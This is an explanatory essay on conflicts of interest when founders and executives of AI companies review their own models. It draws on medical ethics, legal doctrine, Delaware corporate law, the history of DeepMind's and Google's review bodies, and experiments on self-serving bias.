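# Conflicts of interest when founders and executives of AI companies review their own companies' work

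## What review bodies do, and what a conflict of interest is

An AI company deciding whether to release a new model may face demand from customers and a rival that could launch something similar within weeks. Someone first has to judge whether the model is safe enough, for example whether it could help a user design a biochemical weapon, or whether it behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere. The people who make that judgement often include the company's founders and senior executives, who have a conflict of interest because they stand to gain from the model's release. Since 2014, AI companies have set up, reshaped and sometimes abandoned committees, boards and trusts relevant to this conflict.

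The term "review body" covers any board, council, committee or forum that assesses a company's AI work for safety or ethics, whether it makes decisions or only gives advice.

### Four kinds of review

A finished model may go through four kinds of review before the company releases it. The first is usually technical testing, in which researchers try to make the model do harmful things and measure how good it is at dangerous tasks. At many companies, the testers follow a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

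Then someone with authority reads the results and decides whether and how to release the model. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this as a decisive moment, because a company that finds a flaw before deployment can still stop the release. The company can also limit the release by keeping the model behind an interface that lets it screen customers and cut off access. Or it can release a smaller version first and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2.

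Board oversight is the level above both. Directors are responsible for overseeing the company's risks and can replace its senior executives. But many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, rely on information from management. If a board hears about a model only from the people who want to launch it, the board is reviewing their account of the model.

Outside evaluators are people who do not work for the company, such as auditors or a "red team" that attacks the model to find its weak points. The company itself may commission their work.

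Review bodies appear at several of these stages. Their reviews can be binding, which means they can stop a project, or only advisory. Schuett and colleagues' examples of bodies that existed in 2023 include Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had an Institutional Review Committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. From 2021, a Google council of mostly senior executives was also to review DeepMind's work.

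### A definition from medicine

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from a debate about doctors and drug companies. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1993, the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is typically money.

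For someone reviewing an AI model, the primary interest is a sound judgement about whether the model will hurt people. Anything else the reviewer might gain or lose from the decision is a secondary interest. Secondary interests are usually not wrong in themselves. The wish to earn money, for example, is part of why companies build models. Secondary interests become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in the decision.

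Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, later defined a conflict more precisely as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk of undue influence. Because a conflict is a risk, it exists before anyone has decided anything, and even if the decision turns out to be sound. If a reviewer does approve a dangerous model for the sake of a stock price, Thompson would call that a different and worse offence, perhaps negligence or abuse of power. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* concludes that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. Saying that a founder has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse the founder of misconduct.

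People in this position often reply that they would never let money sway them. Thompson answers that outsiders cannot check this, that investigating motives would be intrusive, and that decision makers do not always know their own motives. A cleverer reply is that others should ignore their finances and judge their decisions. That works if the people affected can tell a good decision from a bad one. Patients mostly cannot, and experts may find out only after the damage is done. The same is true of AI models, because the company holds most of the test results and the public first encounters the model after release.

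A reviewer may have to weigh a model's usefulness to medical researchers against its usefulness to a poisoner. Both considerations are part of the reviewer's job, and neither has priority in advance. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation. It differs from a conflict of interest, though the two can look alike, because a reviewer with no stake in the company would face it too. Better committee rules will therefore not remove it.

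### Own work, own gains, own boss

Reviewers engage in self-review when they assess work that they did, manage or gain from. These are quite different situations with different remedies.

A researcher who spends months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and then writes the report on whether it reliably refuses them, is reviewing their own work. This is a conflict of interest even if no money is involved, because finding a flaw would mean admitting a mistake.

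The US Supreme Court considered a close parallel in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania when Williams's challenge to the sentence came before his court, and he refused to step aside. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, found an unconstitutional risk of bias because a judge in that position might be "so psychologically wedded" to the earlier decision as to avoid, even unconsciously, any appearance of having been wrong. Pennsylvania objected that the approval had taken only as long as it takes to read a page and a half, but the court would not treat so grave a decision as a formality. An executive who approved a project at the start and later votes on whether its product is safe has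 much the same conflict, but no constitutional rule requires the executive to step aside.

Suppose a finance chief has never worked on the model but owns shares in the company and sits on the committee that approves releases. This reviewer has no pride of authorship to protect and may read the test results dispassionately, but stands to make more money from one decision than the other. Selling the shares would remove much of the problem for the finance chief, but not for the researcher.

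Reviewing a superior's work creates a different problem. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw while the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer may gain nothing from the release and may have had no part in building the model. Their private judgement can be sound, but the threat can distort or suppress what they tell others. The obvious remedy is to let the engineer report to someone who does not answer to the research lead.

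One person can be in all of these positions at once. For example, an employee may own stock options, have helped to train a model, and have a manager who is sponsoring its launch. Each of these gives the employee a reason to find the model safe.

### What a founder or executive stands to gain

Thompson lists the common secondary interests in medicine: professional advancement, recognition, favours to friends and family, help for students and colleagues and, most prominently, money. The list for a founder or executive of an AI company is similar, with a couple of additions.

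Equity is the most obvious source of conflict, since a successful release can raise the value of a founder's shares by far more than the founder's salary. Equity also gives the founder a reason to be careful, because a disastrous release would lower the share price. But a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, and the harm to other people can exceed that, so a shareholder tends to be less cautious than the public would want. Bonuses that depend on launches or revenue add to the incentive to release.

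People gain reputation by shipping things, and a founder who has said publicly that a breakthrough is coming stands to lose some reputation if it doesn't arrive. Loyalty to colleagues is a subtler influence, because a rejection may waste a year's work by people the reviewer hired and likes.

Fear of losing to rivals can influence even people who own no shares. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, although its own models had not become any safer.

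Belief in the mission is the hardest of these to classify. Some scholars would leave it off the list because they think *conflict of interest* loses its meaning if it covers every commitment a person has. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that a researcher's training, field and personal interest in a topic are part of the scientist's role. A founder could say the same about wanting AI to go well, and that seems right. But founders often hold a more specific belief, that the world will be safer or better off if their own company is ahead. Even if that belief is sincere and correct, it gives the reviewer a reason to approve a model that has nothing to do with the model's test results. In that respect it works like a secondary interest.

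Rules on conflicts of interest mostly deal with money. Thompson argues that this is because money is easier to count, and therefore to regulate, than other interests, even though it is no more corrupting. A founder who gave away every share and took no salary would satisfy most of these rules, but their reputation, mission, colleagues and rivals could still influence their judgment.

A founder's conflict of interest can be more or less severe. For Thompson, severity depends on how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, when the relationship behind it is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. A laboratory technician with a financial tie, for example, is less of a concern than the scientist who runs the trial. The harm is more serious when the primary interest is important, when the consequences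 spread widely, and when nobody independent can review the decision afterwards.

A founder who sits on a release committee scores high on nearly all of these factors. The founder's stake in the company can make up most of their wealth, they have been tied to the company since it began, and there is no settled science of AI risk to limit how much is left to their judgement. Companies differ most on the last factor, which is whether anyone without the same stake can review and reverse the decision.

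### Judging one's own cause

An old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, holds that no one should be judge in their own case. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces its classic statement to the emperor Justinian's code of Roman law. The leading precedent in English law is Bonham's Case of 1610, which held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed practice could not be both judge and party in the same case.

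In its basic form, the maxim bars judges from hearing lawsuits to which they are parties. Courts have extended it to judges who have money at stake or whose friends or relatives do, and in American federal law to any judge whose impartiality someone might reasonably question. In 1852 the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, from a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

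One member's conflict of interest can compromise a whole panel's decision. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court held that there was a violation whether or not Castille's vote was decisive, because judges on a panel persuade one another and no one can measure how much each contributed. That reasoning extends easily to a committee on which a chief executive has one of seven votes.

Vermeule nonetheless thinks the maxim is only half true. Legislators set their own salaries, and each US Supreme Court justice rules on requests for their own recusal. In some cases no impartial body exists, so whoever decides will be judging their own cause. In others, an impartial body would sacrifice too much expertise, independence or energy. Vermeule therefore thinks anyone who objects to a conflict of interest has to ask whether it is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. The conflict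 in reviewing an AI model for release is at least partly avoidable, because a company can find reviewers who own none of its shares, though it is harder to find ones who also understand the model.

The maxim binds courts because higher courts can enforce it. In the United States, the Due Process Clause restrains governments, and a losing party can appeal, as Williams did. A company deciding whether to release its own product is not a government and is not settling a dispute between two parties, so nobody can demand a neutral judge.

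Medicine and psychology have made independent ethical review standard practice for research on human subjects. AI research has been slower to adopt it, or at least to report it. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 26% of the papers that had collected data from people reported an independent ethical review.

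Company law has rules about conflicts of interest, but they exist to protect stockholders. Delaware, the American state whose corporate law matters most here, regulates deals between a company and its own directors. The Delaware Code counts a director as having a "material interest" in a deal only if the director would get something that the company or its stockholders generally would not. A rise in the share price benefits all stockholders, so it doesn't meet that definition. A founder's shares can even reassure a court, because they align the founder's interests with those of other investors, but they also give the founder a stake in finding the model safe.

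Delaware also allows companies to form as public benefit corporations, which are now prevalent in industries that include AI, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty has some legal force. In 2026 a Delaware court held that directors selling control of such a company cannot aim only at the best price for stockholders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

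Under the Delaware Code's chapter on *Public Benefit Corporations*, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in decisions that balance stockholders' interests against the public's, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A founder with a fortune in shares may therefore weigh that fortune against public safety, whereas Lord Cottenham could not judge a canal company's case while holding its shares. The directors also owe the public no duty that its members could enforce. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

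## DeepMind and Google's review council

Company law does little to stop an AI company from putting profit ahead of safety, so the founders of DeepMind tried to get some protection by contract. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the laboratory in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. The two sides negotiated for much of the next seven years over who should have the final word. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told his staff that a board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

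### An ethics board with one known meeting

The terms of the 2014 promise stayed secret until 2019, when Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *1843* magazine, described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies had signed before the sale. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever built any, and prevented Google from taking over the technology on its own. Hodson's source for this, an unnamed person familiar with the deal, thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The companies never published the panel's membership, but a second unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it.

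If the second source was right, the founders had a conflict of interest from the start. They would help decide what happened to technology they had built, and their seats let them keep some control of a company they had just sold. But they also had a financial reason to side with Google. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payout. A founder who voted against Alphabet in 2019 would have been opposing a company that still owed him a large sum.

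The Ethics Board also had a narrow remit. Suleyman said in October 2017 that it dealt with AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. On that description, the board had no reason to review anything DeepMind was already supplying to hospitals or to Google. DeepMind had just set up a second, public group to study the ethics of AI, but it still would not say who belonged to the first. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this silence, arguing in comments published by the Oxford Martin School that it was more important to get a committee on long-term issues right than to do it quickly.

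Elon Musk, a member of the board, hosted its only known meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, in August 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) lists Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff at the time, told Isaacson that Musk left convinced that the board was a sham and that Google would accept no limit on its power.

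Musk and Hoffman attended that meeting as outsiders with no jobs at Google or DeepMind, but they had interests of their own. Google had bought a stake in Musk's company SpaceX that January. Musk had also been an early investor in DeepMind, and since May he had been discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. They launched it as OpenAI in December 2015, with Hoffman among the first backers. DeepMind could hardly keep sharing its plans with two backers of a competitor, and the board did not meet again.

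### The 3-3-3 plan and the end of the talks

Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). From 2016 DeepMind negotiated for a new "3-3-3" board, with three seats for itself, three for Alphabet and three for independent members. The independents would have had the deciding votes whenever the two companies disagreed. Six of the nine members would still have had a stake in DeepMind's work, though the stakes of DeepMind's members would have differed from those of Alphabet's.

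In 2018 the negotiations produced a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points, written before the contract. It never led to the independence that DeepMind wanted.

Meanwhile, DeepMind's bargaining position was weakening. It depended on Alphabet for most of its income and for its funding. In 2017, Hodson reported, it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and still lost £282 million. By 2019 the annual loss had reached £477 million. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said no contract would move without the partners' consent, but the episode showed how easily the parent company could reorganise a part of DeepMind that had its own independent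 review panel.

DeepMind also lost its most senior ally in December 2019, when Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and Sundar Pichai, already head of Google, took over. Hodson had described Page as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google in the same week (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Pichai regarded AI as the key to Google's future, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). That view would have given him a strong reason to keep the company's best AI laboratory under his control.

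The journalist Parmy Olson broke the news of the failed talks in the *Wall Street Journal* on 21 May 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of the report. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In April, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications.

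Olson's sources were unnamed, but DeepMind did not deny the story. A spokesperson said that the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years and still had operational autonomy. That statement appears in Techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money Google had put in.

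DeepMind's founders had a personal stake in the outcome, since independence would have left them with more power over AGI than they had as managers of a subsidiary. Their argument against control by one corporation was therefore also an argument for their own autonomy. This is easy to overlook, especially after reading Google's reply, which makes the dispute look like one between principled founders and a greedy parent company. The independent seats in the 3-3-3 plan were the part of the proposal that addressed the founders' conflict of interest, and they disappeared along with the rest.

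Nobody has explained what happened to the 2014 agreement. Hodson's source thought in 2019 that it was legally solid, and AGI, which the agreement covered, did not yet exist when the talks ended. The agreement may still be in force, or the companies may have replaced or cancelled it.

### How the ATRC worked

Olson identified the board Hassabis had mentioned as the Advanced Technology Review Council, or ATRC, which she called Google's highest review board. The council was already about three years old. Google had set it up to help apply its AI Principles, a list of ethical commitments it published in 2018. 9to5Google pointed out that when Google first described the arrangement in public, it did not name the leaders or members of any of its review groups.

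Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) places the council at the top of three tiers. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, safety and user experience. Above them were a central review team and committees for particular businesses, such as cloud computing and health. The council handled cases that these groups referred to it, as well as the most complex cases and those likely to set a precedent. It also made policies that applied to several products. Google described it as "a rotating committee of senior product, research, and business executives".

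The council's decisions were binding. Google explained in its 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or reject it. If a new application might affect several product areas, they sent it to the ATRC, whose members would "make the final decision". In that respect, DeepMind's new reviewers had more power than many ethics boards, which can only advise.

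Even a council with binding authority decides only the cases that reach it. By 2022 Google's reviewers had completed thousands of reviews, and a committee of busy executives could have looked at only a small share of them, so much depended on which cases lower-level staff chose to escalate. Google has not explained how a DeepMind project was supposed to reach the council, or whether DeepMind could decide that a project did not need the council's review.

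Google published a few of the council's decisions. In 2018 the ATRC backed the cloud business's proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. It later approved a much narrower tool for recognising celebrities. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and ruled that research could continue cautiously but that nobody could launch such a model without a full review under the AI Principles.

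The facial recognition decision counts in the council's favour because Google gave up potential business. A lower committee made a similar choice about lending, so people on Google's payroll can evidently turn down profitable work. In September 2020 a financial company asked Google Cloud to build an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness, a market Google thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project that October, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021). Google's own account describes a smaller body for custom deals, with four senior executives who had to decide unanimously. Google then paused all custom work on creditworthiness.

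But both refusals began with proposals or objections from lower down in the company, and Google chose which decisions to make public. There is no known case in which the ATRC stopped or changed a DeepMind project. Google compared its method to case law because reviewers apply precedents from earlier decisions. According to a Google summary of the process, a ruling by senior executives can become a new precedent. Courts publish their precedents, so anyone can check whether a judge has followed them, but Google published only a handful of its own.

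A commercial launch soon tested the ruling on language models. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that LaMDA, its conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews. The company was also holding back Imagen, an image generator, because it had found social biases in the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four months later Google opened Bard, a chatbot that used a version of LaMDA, to the public. The ATRC's 2021 ruling required a full review of Bard first. Google has not disclosed whether the council itself took part, or whether any member objected.

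### Who sat on the council

Reports from 2021 said that Suleyman, who had been at Google for more than a year, was a member of the ATRC and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was to join. None of the reports named Hassabis or Legg. As far as is publicly known, Suleyman was the only DeepMind co-founder on the ATRC, and he no longer worked at DeepMind when the ATRC took over the reviewing.

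The confusion is understandable, because Hodson's source had placed all three founders on the earlier Ethics Board, a separate body with a different job. The ATRC's membership also rotated, so a 2021 list does not show who was on the committee a year later. Suleyman left Google altogether in January 2022.

Suleyman's main conflict was that he was reviewing a laboratory he had helped to found. His reputation rested partly on DeepMind's successes, he had been friends with Hassabis since their school days, and he had helped to choose the laboratory's early direction. His move to the parent company did not change any of this. He no longer reported to Hassabis, which removed one source of pressure, but he was now an executive of the company that wanted to use DeepMind's research. In his favour, he had argued for outside control longer than almost anyone at DeepMind.

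Ibrahim had no record as a founder to defend, but she still worked at DeepMind and helped to run it. Her responsibilities include operations, policy, communications, and governance and ethics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. On the ATRC she could have had to judge projects that her own staff had already cleared. Rejecting one would have been bad news for her colleagues and her chief executive, and might have suggested that DeepMind's own review had missed something. She probably also knew more about the work than anyone else on the council.

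The other members were senior Google executives, who had little reason to protect DeepMind's pride but whose company needed DeepMind's work to pay off. Google had bought the laboratory for about $600 million and had covered its losses since. DeepMind supplied its services to other companies in the group and mentioned this research and development work in its accounts for 2021 (DeepMind, 2022). An executive could therefore be asked to judge a model that their own product needed. Executives also tend to hold a lot of company stock, so a successful launch could benefit them both as product heads and as shareholders.

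A parent company's executives do not always benefit from approving a subsidiary's work. In 2021 Google still had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain, which competed with DeepMind for computing power and prestige. A research executive loyal to Brain might have had reason to find fault with a DeepMind project. Someone from a product group might have dismissed long-term safety research because it would never make money.

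These conflicts need different remedies. Google could have avoided Suleyman's attachment to DeepMind by giving the seat to someone with no history there. Replacing one product executive with another would have changed little, because anyone in that job has the same interest. To remove that interest, Google would have had to appoint people whose pay and careers did not depend on its products, which is roughly what the independent seats in the 3-3-3 plan were for.

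Even a sincere reviewer could have trouble keeping commercial interests out of the decision. In its 2022 account of how reviewers assess risk, Google asked them to consider the harm of *not* launching a product as well as the harm of launching it. This is reasonable, because delaying a good medical tool can lead to deaths. But an executive who wants a product for its revenue can make the same argument, and colleagues, or even the executive, may not be able to tell whether the motive is revenue or preventing harm.

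Outsiders cannot judge how serious any of this was in practice. Google has not published a full list of members for any date, or said whether the council decided by majority or unanimously. It is not known whether Suleyman or anyone else ever withdrew from a decision, or whether the council had a rule about this. When the council discussed DeepMind, either DeepMind's people took part in judging their own laboratory, or they left the room and only Google's executives remained.

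### DeepMind's own committees

DeepMind was reviewing its projects internally well before 2021. In a 2022 article on the release of AlphaFold, it described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to consider projects, papers and collaborations. A year later, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Google DeepMind (2023) instead described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which it said had held regular reviews for more than five years. That would date the council to 2018 or earlier, so it was probably the older committee under a new name.

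A dedicated team started each review by working with researchers to find out whether a proposed model raised ethical or safety concerns. If it did, the team and the model's developers wrote an assessment of its risks and benefits and updated it as the work went on. The most advanced models also went through tests. At the time, the language-model tests that the company already used dealt mainly with harmful content and fairness. DeepMind was still developing tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

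The council read this material and recommended whether the project should go ahead and on what conditions. DeepMind described it as an advisory body, but a project team would find it hard to ignore a recommendation from the company's senior leaders. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024) described the same council as assessing research, projects and collaborations, so its remit went beyond finished models. This is useful because a reviewer who sees a project early can change it before the company has spent much money on it.

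The council's members were a rotating group of DeepMind's senior leaders from different teams. Rotation keeps one person from dominating the decisions for years. But reviewers are likely to submit their own work later, so a research director who blocks a colleague's model may then need that colleague's approval. DeepMind has named Ibrahim and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, as the council's two chairs. Both their jobs include looking after safety, which gives them a professional reason to find problems, but they answer to the same chief executive as the people who build the models.

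Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and now its chief AGI scientist, leads one of the company's review bodies, the AGI Safety Council, which works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on extreme risks from very powerful systems. He expressed concern about those risks publicly before most of the industry did, and few people understand them better. He also has a founder's clear conflict of interest, because he is assessing the dangers of a project to which he has given his career. DeepMind has not disclosed who else belongs to the council or whether the council can stop anything.

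In its 2023 statement, DeepMind said only that it was exploring a system in which each new model would start in a risk category based on the abilities its developers expected, with protections to match. Anyone who wanted weaker protections would have to make the case to an expert committee, using evidence from tests. The safeguards would stay in place by default, so people with an interest in weakening them would have to argue for it rather than wait for nobody to object, though it would still matter who chose the experts.

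### Google's review forums since 2023

Google has not announced that it closed the ATRC, but it seems to have stopped using the name. The company described the council in detail in 2021 and again in the 2022 post, but the governance chapter of its annual report for 2022 does not mention it. Google wrote in the report's introduction that it had recently moved the central review team into its company-wide compliance office. By October 2023, DeepMind was telling the British government about a "Responsible AI Council" of senior Google executives that assessed new and high-risk issues, much as the ATRC had. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) referred only to oversight by senior management.

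The Responsible AI Council probably replaced the ATRC in 2022 or 2023, perhaps with many of the same members, though the two may have existed side by side for a while. Either way, the body that Hassabis presented to his staff as DeepMind's reviewer had disappeared from Google's public descriptions within about two years.

In April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain under Hassabis. Google combined its two AI laboratories to speed up its response to ChatGPT, and the new unit later built Gemini, the family of models behind many of Google's products. A few months after ChatGPT took off, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

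The 2023 merger made it harder to separate a founder's conflict of interest from the parent company's. Before it, Hassabis ran a research laboratory that had some distance from Google's products, and Google's executives decided what to do with its work. He now leads the unit that makes the models Google most needs. If he approves a release, he is both a founder judging his own laboratory and a senior Google executive supplying the company's main products.

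The approval of models has moved closer to the people who build them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), new models go to "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". Other forums review the products that use the models. A model needs the Launch Review forum's approval, which gives the forum a power that DeepMind's older council did not formally have. But the forum belongs to the organisation that makes the model. Google did not list the forum's members in the report, so outsiders do not know whether Hassabis or Legg takes part, how many reviewers work on Gemini, or what happens if the reviewers disagree.

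Google now publishes more about the results of its reviews than it did in the ATRC's time. For Gemini 3, it released a report on how it tested the model for severe risks and why it judged the model safe to deploy. Readers can look for gaps in that reasoning, which they couldn't do with the ATRC's unpublished decisions. But they still see only Google's case for a release that has already happened. If the forum held a model back for six months, or approved one over an objection, the public may never find out.

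Management can also change the standards that reviewers apply. Google's reviewers still work from the AI Principles, which the company rewrote in February 2025. It dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Internal reviewers could then no longer hold the company to those commitments.

The other body in Google's 2026 account, the AGI Futures Council, draws its members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. It gives management and the board "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, so it is advisory and does not approve individual models. Its subjects include technical safety and security, as well as scientific "moonshots" and spreading the benefits of the technology. It is the nearest thing Google now has to the ethics board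 of 2014 in that it considers AGI before it arrives, although that board was supposed to control the technology.

The directors on the council may make some difference, because a member of Alphabet's board can raise a concern with people who can replace the chief executive. How much difference depends on which directors sit on the council, and Google does not name them in its report. Alphabet's board includes people with no job at the company, but also Pichai, Page and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin. Senior managers are also full members of the council, so it is partly advising its own members.

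Some shareholders had asked for a clearer separation. In a proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), they asked how Alphabet's board resolved tensions between the AI Principles and the company's financial goals. The proposal would have changed the charter of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee to make it responsible for overseeing AI and for checking that management applied the principles in full. Stock exchange rules require every member of an audit committee to be independent of management, but not all members of the AGI Futures Council are. Alphabet's stockholders rejected the proposal. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, so they could have decided the outcome on their own.

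## Why people misjudge work they have a stake in

The forum that approves Google's models belongs to the organisation that builds them. An arrangement like this does harm only if people with a stake in a model judge it worse than other people would. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The people who review a model gain if the company releases it.
2. A stake like this shifts the decisions of honest people as well as dishonest ones.
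3. The evidence about a model's dangers is uncertain enough to leave room for the shift.
4. Nobody without the same stake corrects the result.

If all four are true, a company will release some models that a disinterested reviewer would have held back.

The easiest premise to accept is that reviewers, or at least founders and most executives, gain from approving a release. But they may also lose something if the release goes badly, so their incentive depends on how the possible gains and losses compare.

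### Different costs

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model brings the world 100 units of benefit but might cause 10,000 units of harm. If *p* is the chance of the harm, the release is worthwhile when 100 is more than *p* × 10,000, or when *p* is below 1%.

Suppose the reviewer would receive 1% of the benefit but bear only 0.1% of the harm. The reviewer would gain 1 and might lose 10, and so gains on average from approving the model as long as *p* is below 10%. If the chance of harm is 5%, the world loses 400 on average from approval while the reviewer gains 0.5, so the reviewer approves the model despite understanding the risk perfectly.

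More generally, let *B* be the benefit and *H* the harm. The reviewer receives a share *s* of the benefit and bears a share *k* × *s* of the harm. A self-interested reviewer approves the release when

*s* × *B* > *p* × *k* × *s* × *H*, or *p* < *B* / (*k* × *H*).

A reviewer with a *k* of 1 has the same threshold as the public, and one with a *k* of 0.1 has a threshold ten times too high. An employee who would get no bonus for a launch but would lose their job after a disaster has a *k* above 1. Their threshold is too low, so they may block models that would do more good than harm.

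The share *s* cancels out, so a founder with a fifth of the company and an engineer with a few shares would have the same threshold if they cared only about their own gains and losses. But most people also care about others. If the reviewer gives the public's gains and losses a weight *w*, the threshold becomes

*p* < (*s* + *w*) / (*k* × *s* + *w*) × *B* / *H*.

With *k* still at 0.1, a reviewer whose *w* equals *s* accepts risks up to about 1.8%. If *w* is only a tenth of *s*, the limit rises to 5.5%. The size of the stake now matters, because it takes more concern for the public to offset a founder's fortune than to offset an engineer's few shares.

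A company could reduce this problem by changing reviewers' incentives, for example by ending bonuses for launches, but only if reviewers also estimate the risk correctly.

### Biased judgement

A reviewer can have the right threshold and still misjudge *p*. Suppose the true chance of harm is 2%, but a reviewer who hopes for a release sincerely estimates it at 0.8%. That reviewer will approve the model and believe they have protected the public. The errors multiply if the reviewer's threshold is also too high. Someone who halves every risk and has a threshold of 10% will accept real risks of up to 20%.

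This bias is hard to measure outside a laboratory because people choose their own side. A lawyer may take a case because it looks strong, and a founder may start an AI company because they already expect AI to go well. In both cases the optimism may have come before the stake. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed a series of bargaining experiments and concluded that people evaluate information selectively, in their own favour. In the experiments on legal disputes, two people read the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, one as the injured plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other as the defendant. Both then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and they earned a reward for an accurate guess. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high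 as the defendants'.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate a lawsuit settlement in pairs, as plaintiff and defendant. Their course grades depended partly on how well they negotiated. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without special help, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did. The judge had awarded $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

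*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment that varied when people learned which side they were on. Some participants knew their role before they read the case, while others read it and made their guesses first. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, probably because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later. Like the participants in those pairs, a founder always knows which side they are on before the test results arrive.

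The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on the timing of roles and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They considered the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis gave most weight to the hypothesis of no effect.

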